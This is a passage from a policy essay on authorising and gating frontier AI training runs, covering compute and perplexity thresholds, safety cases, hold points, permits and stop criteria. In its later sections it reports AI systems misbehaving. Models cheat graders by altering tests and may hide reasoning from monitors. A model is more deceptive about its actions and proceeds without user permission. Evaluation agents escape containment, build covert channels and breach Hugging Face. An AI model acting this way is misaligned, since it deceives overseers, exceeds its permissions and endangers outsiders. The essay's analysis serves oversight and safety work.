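Sorting by compute can also put a run in too high a tier, because a large run may fail. Caputo cites reports from late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed by their latest big pre-training runs. Those runs would still have been in the top tier by FLOP.

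Counting compute over the model's whole history, not just the latest run, removes some of these errors. California's law counts the original training together with later fine-tuning and RL. The EU's act also refers to cumulative compute. But under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies a model generally takes on the original maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the hypothetical model, that would be about 10^26 FLOP, so an outside company could do the hacking run fourteen times without reaching the threshold.

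Counting the whole history would put every small job on the same weights in the top tier. Even an hour of fine-tuning to make the model more polite would be assigned all 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher's separate limit for post-training avoids this by counting only the new work, but the hypothetical cluster would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 42 minutes, so the limit would still cover a great many ordinary jobs. Miotti and colleagues require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of FLOP. That seems to be the right criterion, but a reviewer cannot apply it by counting FLOP.

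### Why compute is still worth counting

Belfield gives the main argument for using compute anyway, which is that it can be known before training. Regulating by capability would be more direct, he writes, but people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deploying it, when someone may already have stolen it. A compute threshold also spares nearly everyone, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs. Those companies can easily afford the cost of review, and Belfield expected each to carry out one or two such runs a year. He admits that the case for his scenarios would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or algorithms improved significantly.

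He expected the threshold to rise over time, so that it would keep covering only a small number of frontier systems. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it must fall, because algorithmic progress lowers the compute that a dangerous capability requires. Both can be right, because the threshold serves two purposes. It should rise with the frontier if the aim is to examine models that may have unknown abilities, but it has to fall each year, and cover more and more developers, if the aim is to control a known ability such as helping a novice make a pathogen. A gate for frontier training runs is mainly meant to deal with unknown abilities, so a rising threshold is more reasonable there than in a treaty.

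Compute is best used to flag runs for closer review, and it is poor evidence that a run is safe. A developer can also split a job across several small clusters, which makes its total compute harder for outsiders to see.

### What developers' capability tiers require during training

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two main capability levels. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, uses three numbered tiers and describes them more concretely.

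In biology, a Tier 2 model gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. There are also tiers for loss of control, and OpenAI calls these exploratory except for the ones on AI improving itself. At the highest loss-of-control tier, monitoring the model and its reasoning can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

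Many of a tier's consequences take effect at release. *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only some internal uses. Under the separate *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating also affects models still inside the company. A 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that a High rating triggers security controls in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, it probably also triggers safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use. The security controls matter during training because they protect the weights.

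A Critical rating applies to development itself, but the same post pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at that level. The 2025 framework set only a default of halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI then said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching levels that were only hypothetical when it wrote the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging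 Face* (2026). It confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September.

OpenAI also began using a simpler kind of tier that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring applies to all RL training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and to all use of Astra with tools. Comparing a model with a known one is cruder than describing possible harms, but staff can do it quickly and without arguing over whether a particular attack counts as sophisticated.

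Anthropic used to tie each capability threshold to an "AI Safety Level", a package of security and deployment safeguards. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Its February 2026 policy still has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping with chemical and biological weapons, with a higher threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic no longer promises to stop training whenever safeguards fall behind. It commits instead to publishing risk reports and a roadmap for its safeguards, so crossing a threshold during a run leads to an assessment but does not automatically halt training.

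Google DeepMind's equivalent is the "critical capability level", a level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The September 2025 version of its framework sets these levels for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. During development, the levels mainly determine how strongly the company should protect the model's weights. That version also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach certain levels in AI research.

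The three companies' levels do not line up exactly, and each company decides when its own model has reached one. A more serious problem for sorting runs is that all these levels describe a finished model.

### Forecasting a tier and checking the forecast

Developers can forecast surprisingly well how accurately a large model will predict text. They train several small models, measure the average prediction error, called the loss, and extend the curve to larger runs. Suppose small runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP give losses of 1.000, 0.918 and 0.852. (The numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve is typical.) The second improvement is about four-fifths of the first. If that pattern continues, the loss will be about 0.800 at 10^25 FLOP, 0.759 at 10^26 and 0.742 by the end of the 90-day run.

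Predicting danger from loss is much harder. Measures of practical ability follow loss more closely than they follow compute, but the relationship is noisy, and a useful ability may appear suddenly. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that manages each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 67% of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore turns an attack that almost never works into one that usually does, and a forecaster testing small models may see only that the attack fails.

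A forecast should therefore be a range, and a run should go into the highest tier the range touches. OpenAI already does something similar with finished models. It treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may reveal more capability. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

Small runs can also test behaviour. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluation to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This order is sensible, though a small RL run may end before unwanted behaviour appears.

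Once the real run is under way, evaluators can test checkpoints against the forecast. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a fresh assessment whenever "effective compute" had increased fourfold since the last one. Effective compute adjusts raw FLOP for better algorithms, so it partly corrects the fixed-threshold problem. Google DeepMind aimed at the time to reassess after every sixfold increase. If the hypothetical run had its first test at 10^25 FLOP, on day 2.9, the fourfold rule would require further tests around days 12 and 46. Nearly half the computation would come after day 46, so the developer would need another test at the end.

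Checkpoints tend to look weaker than the finished model. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and much of the visible improvement comes then. A pre-trained model is also bad at following instructions or using tools, so evaluators have to fine-tune the checkpoint briefly before they test it, and should still add a margin to the results.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

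In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing risk tiers on a model's loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, and agree on limits that none of them will cross until safety methods reach a stated milestone.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the four tokens that actually appeared in a text. Their product is 0.04, and the negative natural logarithm of 0.04 is 3.22. Dividing by four tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

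OpenAI measures its models by their log-perplexity on its internal code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results started to appear when the company began posing open mathematical problems to a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Perplexity is attractive for sorting runs because developers can forecast it from small models and measure it on any checkpoint without tools or further training. It also reflects better algorithms, which FLOP counts miss. Pachocki's examples are less convincing as evidence of a causal link. thezvi accepts his account of the mathematics but points out that everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value, so whoever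 set a perplexity limit would not know which abilities lay beyond it.

In practice, scores are hard to compare across laboratories because they use different test texts and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and another cuts it into 125. If both models have a total error of 80, the first scores 0.80 per token and the second 0.64, although they predict the passage equally well. On OpenAI's scale, that gap of 0.16 is slightly larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems. Dividing the error by bytes instead of tokens removes the gap in this example, since both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has suggested this change.

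Microsoft has also shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819. Suleyman called this access a special case. A shared limit would need a test set that every developer can use and none can train on, presumably held by an outside body.

Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from reasoning. OpenAI concedes that working through a problem step by step greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Perplexity barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so a tier based on it would have treated nearly three years of OpenAI's progress as almost nothing. A developer could stay under a perplexity limit by moving effort from pre-training into RL, just as it could under a FLOP threshold.

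Google DeepMind researchers have also objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki warns that as models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. Tiers spaced equally by score would then be too coarse where the risk was greatest.

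OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and they would base permission to pass the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model, according to OpenAI. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they have not said where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. thezvi notes that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific alternative metric. Perplexity looks better than FLOP as a measure of pre-training, but it does not help with RL runs, which FLOP already handles worst.

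### Three runs and the cost of getting them wrong

A simple scheme might first sort runs into three tiers by compute, with runs below 10^25 FLOP at the bottom, those between 10^25 and 10^26 in the middle, and anything larger at the top. A reviewer would then consider what the finished model might be able to do and what the model can access during training, and raise the tier if either is worrying. Run A below is the hypothetical 90-day run, Run B is the hacking run that follows it, and Run C trains a model of 8 billion weights from scratch on 4 trillion tokens.

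| Run | FLOP in this run | Tier by compute | Capability forecast and access | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pre-training, 100,000 chips, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | Top | May exceed any existing model; no tools | Top |
| B: RL on A's model, 10,000 chips, 20 days | 7 × 10^24 | Bottom | May reach Critical in cybersecurity; uses tools | Top |
| C: small model, 1,000 chips, about 6 days | 1.9 × 10^23 | Bottom | Well below existing models; no tools | Bottom |

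Sorting by compute alone puts Run B in the wrong tier. Counting the compute from the model's whole training history would put Run B in the top tier, but it would put the politeness training there too, so a reviewer still has to ask what the new training teaches the model.

Putting a run in too high a tier mostly causes delay. At a dollar per chip per hour, a two-week review of Run B would cost about $3.4 million if its chips stood idle, and less if they had other work. For Run C, the same wait would cost $336,000, about two and a half times as much as the run itself, and would last longer than the run. A university or a small company might give up on the run. Too many harmless runs in the top tier also wear out the reviewers, who start signing forms without reading them, as happens on industrial sites when every crew wants a permit at the start of the shift.

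If Run B is put in too low a tier, a model learning to attack computers might train without the isolation and monitoring meant for such work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Counting only the $1 billion, the two-week review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an incident by about one in 300. That figure is rough, and nobody can measure a probability that small for a model that doesn't exist yet. The calculation also doesn't reflect that the developer bears the delay while strangers would bear most of the harm.

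Monitoring a run costs less than delaying it. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Run B costs about $4.8 million in chip time, so even if all of it were inference, monitoring would add less than $1 million. A reviewer who is unsure about a run like this can reasonably put it in the top tier, start it under full isolation and monitoring, and move it down if early checkpoints are weaker than forecast. This reverses the usual burden of proof in doubtful cases, and it works only if runs can be moved down quickly enough that developers don't contest every initial classification.

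## Authorising a run: the application, the safety case and the hold points

Once a run has a risk tier, its developer can apply for permission to start it. The developer describes the run and argues that it is safe enough, someone else checks the argument, and a person with the power to refuse makes a decision and records it. OpenAI began introducing a procedure like this internally in September 2026, and a government regulator could use most of the same steps.

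### What the developer submits and who decides

The application has to describe the planned run precisely enough that an inspector could later tell whether the developer had departed from the plan. For pre-training, it must list the planned FLOP, the data centre and its chips, the training data, and the people who can copy a checkpoint. For RL, it must also list the starting weights, the tasks, the tools the model may use and the way graders score it, because these determine what the model learns. The developer also submits a safety case and a forecast of the finished model's abilities.

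*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a safety case usually informs a decision: the developer writes it, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides, such as a board or a regulator. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise, so a reviewer who runs out of time has to say no.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports how OpenAI wants to review its own RL runs. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case, and OpenAI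 plans to count this in performance reviews.

Individual vetoes are stricter than OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can reject its advice. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all of them. That seems right, since executives of the same company are likely to feel the same pressure to launch on time.

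Outsiders have begun to review some of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, and one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data when an evaluation needs them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The announced terms provide for access and published reports, which can inform a decision but don't give assessors a vote on it.

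The reviewer can approve the run, approve it with conditions, or refuse. When a long-running model misbehaved in internal use in 2026, OpenAI's response resembled a conditional approval. OpenAI withdrew access and restored it in limited form only after building new evaluations from the failures, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was an outright refusal. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. OpenAI still hoped to do more RL on the same base model. Whoever issues a refusal therefore has to state whether it covers only the current weights for the proposed use or everything the developer might build from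 them.

Approval should lapse on a fixed date or at a fixed amount of compute, whichever comes first. It should also lapse if the run doesn't start promptly, because forecasts and security tests become outdated. A new discovery can undermine the safety case before approval lapses. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run as soon as someone finds a problem, such as a new vulnerability, that may invalidate the safety case.

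### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case supports claims, such as "an agent in this RL run cannot reach systems outside the cluster", with evidence and an argument. The evidence is what people have measured or inspected, and the argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. Buhl and colleagues add a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the case holds, and an objective, which is the level of safety required. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or higher.

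It is easy to leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues point to a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough.

To support the containment claim for Run B, the 20-day RL run on hacking tasks, the developer would need to establish three things.

- No open route leads out of the cluster. The developer argues this from the design and supports it with network diagrams, firewall settings and scans. OpenAI, for example, uses sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate the job from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet.
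- The agent cannot open a route that the developer has closed. Here the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an enemy would. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents that they are supposed to be isolated from.
- The cluster stays as it was when the testers attacked it. Staff have plenty of time to change a setting during a 20-day run, so the developer needs a freeze on changes, or a log of them and a fresh test after each one.

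Red-teaming gives weaker support than it may appear to. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to escape and all fail, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the chance of escape is below about three in 3,000, or one in 1,000, per attempt. If Run B contains two million attempts at tasks, that rate would allow 2,000 escapes. Testers would need about six million failed escape attempts, with no successes, to show by testing alone that they should expect fewer than one escape. That is three times the number of attempts in the run. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the design, such as the absence of any physical connection to the internet.

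The model also gets better at attacking during the run, so a cluster that withstood it on day 1 may not withstand it on day 20, after almost three weeks of hacking practice. OpenAI's guidelines recommend red-teaming the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure with checkpoints from frontier training runs, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend a safety analysis before such a test, which is sensible because the test asks a capable model to try to escape.

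OpenAI's September 2026 incident shows how a safety case like this can fail. The DNS misconfiguration left a route to outside systems open, so a claim that the model could not reach them would have been false. Monitoring worked better. According to Business Today, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the breach. If that person had decided to intervene two minutes later, OpenAI's *Control Room* could have halted the model's output about 21 minutes after the breach.

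A developer might replace the claim "the agent cannot get out" with "no escape will last longer than 30 minutes". The second claim is easier to support, but the developer then has to argue that 30 minutes outside would be harmless, which is hard to believe of a model being trained to attack computers. A better safety case makes both claims and treats fast detection as a second line of defence.

Containment does not show whether the model would try to escape. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will examine the claims about this that thezvi lists: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence. Apollo plans to have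 six people at OpenAI for four months, longer than the hypothetical 90-day run, so work at that pace would mostly inform the next permit.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In guidelines published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The guidelines' three parts cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

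The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. During RL, a model may find that it can score highly by cheating, for example by altering the test its program is supposed to pass. If the grader rewards this, training makes the cheating more common. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends using both AI agents and people to find faulty training tasks, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a rate that would block the run.

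OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If a grader penalises a model for writing down its plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down, and the developer would then lose one of its best means of monitoring. OpenAI evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment.

The operational part contains the dissent report and the vetoes. It also calls for audits, with enough access for auditors to verify the claims in the safety case. Under the investigation part, researchers would find out how the behaviour arose, for example by removing part of the training and checking whether it still appears. OpenAI would then publish its conclusions and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

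All this applies to RL and does not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes. It does not cover pre-training either. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each level of capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

thezvi thinks the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his worries is that it works by enumeration. A team can list the known ways for a run to go wrong, show that it has dealt with each, and still miss a danger that is not on the list. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. For Run B this would make a real difference. A thousand failed escape attempts would leave the containment claim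 intact, but they would be strong evidence against any claim that the model does not want to escape.

### The engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues would probably accept much of OpenAI's list but object that it starts too late. In safety engineering, a team begins the safety case when it begins the design and keeps revising it until the system goes out of service. The AI research papers they reviewed mostly use safety cases after development, to justify deploying a finished model. By then, changing how the model is built is expensive. They suggest that developers consider earlier whether to alter pre-training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or whether to build an architecture whose reasoning people cannot read.

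"Paper safety" is a term for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people think and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism echoes a long debate among safety engineers.

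OpenAI's guidelines address part of this objection because they apply while the developer is still training the model. But a case that begins with RL takes the pre-trained model as given, including any dangerous knowledge it learned from its data. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate case for pre-training, since the stages affect one another. This makes gating harder, because any system of gates needs a decision at each stage. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a single case from the first plan to the model's retirement and asking for a decision on the current version at each gate.

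Better methods may not be enough to make safety cases reliable. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that developed them, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics in those industries have long warned that a weak case can give false assurance. Although a well-written safety case is not proof of safety, a regulator has good reason to require one because it exposes the developer's reasoning to criticism.

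### Where to put the hold points

A hold point is a gate within a run that has already begun. A run can be a series of linked jobs, so gates between its stages are also hold points. Hold points are most useful just before the danger changes.

| Gate | Question for the reviewer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Can the developer protect the weights of a model this capable? | Forecast from small runs; security tests |
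| Capability checks during pre-training | Is the model still within its forecast? | Tests on checkpoints |
| Before RL | Will containment hold against this model as it improves? | Network design; red-teaming with a checkpoint |
| Before internal deployment | Will the model behave safely with real access? | Alignment tests; records of the RL run |
| Before work on a successor | Could the model corrupt or speed up later training beyond human control? | Records of internal use; outside assessment |
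| Before release | Can outsiders misuse it? | Misuse tests; tests of safeguards |

OpenAI's safety reviews before internal and external deployment already serve as two of these gates. In its November 2026 account of them, OpenAI wrote that it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, alignment and system-level controls matter more. The reviewer at each gate therefore has to judge a new argument. If a model was safe only because it had no internet connection, that is not evidence that it will be safe at the next stage.

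A board committee oversees these decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, which leaves OpenAI some freedom over which ones the group sees. A review at the end of research also comes too late to settle whether the company could protect the weights during pre-training, so that question needs a separate, earlier gate.

A run can either pause for the results of each capability check or continue during testing. Suppose testing a checkpoint takes five days. At a dollar per chip per hour, each pause would cost the hypothetical run $12 million. Pausing for all three checks during the run would cost $36 million, a sixth of its total chip cost. If the run continued during the day 12 check, the model would have received 42% more computation than the tested checkpoint by the time the results came in, compared with 11% more for the day 46 check.

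Letting a pre-training run continue during testing is usually reasonable, because the model has no tools and the developer can forbid any use of new checkpoints until the results arrive. An RL run with tools should wait, because the model acts while it trains and may already be more dangerous than the checkpoint the evaluators are testing.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says that a fully autonomous version is not happening and that nobody should pursue it unless it can be done safely. But models already do part of the research, so a developer needs a rule for when it may use a new model in that work.

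Anthropic already has an experimental 14-day wait. Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation goes further and includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement as one of its five principles. A legislature could set such a limit as a longer wait, such as 60 to 90 days.

How much a wait delays the next model depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a developer would need 120 days to create its next model using the new one, which makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. During the wait, researchers keep using the old model, so they lose a third of a day's progress each day. A 14-day wait then delays the next model by about five days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the delays are about nine days and 60 days. A fixed wait therefore causes the longest delay when progress is accelerating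 most, which is also when people most need time to check.

A two-week wait may be too short to find concerning capabilities. According to TechBriefly (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and discovered such capabilities only after two months. A 14-day wait would have ended long before that discovery, and a 60-day wait at about the same time as it. This is one old model, and automated tests have become much faster since. Still, the failures that OpenAI found in its long-running model appeared only when employees used it, which suggests that some of the waiting time should go to limited, closely monitored use.

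The rule should state which tests the developer must finish before the waiting period ends, because waiting alone produces no evidence. Each checkpoint should have its own waiting period, starting when the developer saves it. If the wait started only when training ends, a developer could avoid it by using a checkpoint from the week before. The exemption for safety research causes a similar problem, because a better method of training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more capable.

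### Comparison with drugs and aircraft

Medicines and aircraft also need approval before the public may use them, and in both cases the regulator approves something stable. A drug company must make its drug to the approved specification, and anyone with a laboratory can check a batch. An aircraft maker gets a certificate for a design, builds each aircraft to it, and needs further approval for significant changes. The regulator can therefore learn a good deal about the hundredth aircraft from tests on the prototype.

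Authorising a training run is more like authorising a clinical trial than approving a finished product, because the run is meant to change the model and there is no finished product to test. In the United States, before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to object. The company usually begins with a few dozen volunteers, moves to a few hundred and then to thousands, and the agency can halt the trial at any stage. Hold points in a training run work in much the same way, with small exposures before large ones.

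The comparison with drug trials is weaker when it comes to who is at risk. A bad reaction in a trial usually harms only the volunteer who took the drug, but an agent that escapes from a training run can reach people who never agreed to the run. A reviewer of training runs should therefore demand more than a reviewer of early trials.

Once training ends, a model's weights are fixed, which gives it a stable specification of sorts. An inspector can confirm that a company is running the same weights that evaluators tested. But the inspector can't tell from the weights what the model will do with a new tool or an unusual instruction, whereas a medicine's formula and dose do much more to determine its effects. Release approval can adopt the rule from drug approval that a company must report changes to the product, but for a model the product has to include the tools and access as well as the weights.

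### A permit for the 90-day run

The permit below covers Run A, the hypothetical pre-training run on 100,000 chips. A real permit would list a name and telephone number beside each role.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Pre-train one model with a trillion weights on about 52 trillion tokens of listed data, at one data centre. No tools and no RL. |
| Compute limit | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 10% above the plan |
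| Forecast tier | Top; may exceed any existing model |
| Safeguards | Isolated cluster; encrypted checkpoints; two people needed to copy one; a register of every copy |
| Hold points | Tests at 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP (about days 3, 12 and 46) and at the end |
| Use of checkpoints | Testing only, until a reviewer approves another use |
| Stop criteria | Unexplained copy of a checkpoint; result above the forecast range; test results more than seven days late; failure of access logs |
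| May stop the run alone | Head of safety; duty engineer on each shift; outside evaluator |
| May approve changes | Head of research and head of safety together, after outside review |
| Expiry | 105 days after the start, or at the compute limit; void if the run has not begun within 30 days |
| Closing | The security lead accounts for every copy of the weights |

At constant speed, the run would reach its compute limit on day 98, so the extra week allows for breakdowns. The seven-day deadline lets training continue during the tests, with the day-3 results still due before the day-12 check. The evaluators also need chips set aside for them, because a developer that is behind schedule will be tempted to use those chips for training.

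Run B would need a separate permit even though it uses the same model. The permit's scope would list every tool and service the agent can access, and its safeguards would include the containment measures. Training would pause during each check. The permit would also need one more stop criterion, a confirmed attempt by the agent to leave the cluster, whether or not it succeeded.

### How gates fail

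Approval can become routine when everyone knows the launch date. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to warn that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes security concerns seriously. If the employees' account is accurate, the executives had the warning before the tests and no rule required them to wait.

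A shrinking review period is a visible sign of the same problem. TechBriefly's sources said that testers who had once been given six months got less than a week for OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and blamed the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A regulator can set a minimum review time, even though it cannot inspect a culture directly. It can also publish how often reviewers refuse applications or add conditions, since a gate that has passed all of its first fifty applications warrants an audit.

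The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an internal gate can work, but it was a fairly easy test. According to thezvi, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. Refusing to start a run that the company expected to be profitable would be a stronger test.

Developers may also write their evidence just to get a run approved. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is a well-known example of this problem. It was completed in 2005, a year before a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard that the work should have revealed.

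A training team faces the same temptation and has more ways to give in to it. It can choose tests the model does well on, stop red-teaming after the first clean week, or train the model on tasks that closely resemble the evaluation. A dissent report makes this harder, particularly if its author can choose new tests and see the results that the training team left out. But the author still works for the same company, so for a top-tier run it would be better if an outside evaluator ran some tests that the developer had never seen.

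Changes made after approval are harder to catch because each one may look small. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing let an automatic flight-control system move the tail about four times as far as the original safety analysis had assumed. Some of the regulators who had reviewed that analysis did not learn of the change. The system later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Compute is a poor measure for detecting such changes, just as it is for sorting runs. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues require a new case once further training uses more than 10% of the pre-training compute. Run B uses less than a quarter of that amount, so a developer could approve the model as a harmless text predictor, then train it to attack computers without needing a new case. The permit should instead list the kinds of change that end it, whatever their size: new tasks or graders,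 a new tool, a new network connection, or any new use for a checkpoint.

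## Deciding when a run must stop

A stop criterion is an event that requires staff to halt the run. The permit for the 90-day run listed four, including an unexplained copy of a checkpoint. The people who write the criteria should settle them before training begins, while nobody has a launch date or an idle cluster to worry about.

An OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the timing matters. On 27 June, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a systematic search for open network connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents had turned an internal software package server into a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Another team had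 noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* recounts, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or its significance.

The on-call staff knew roughly what the agents were doing, but they had to judge during the evaluation whether it was bad enough to stop the run. A port sweep can easily look like ordinary work in a test of hacking skills. A criterion written beforehand, such as "stop if agents on separate tasks communicate without approval", would have left them much less to judge. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

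### Stopping boundaries in drug trials

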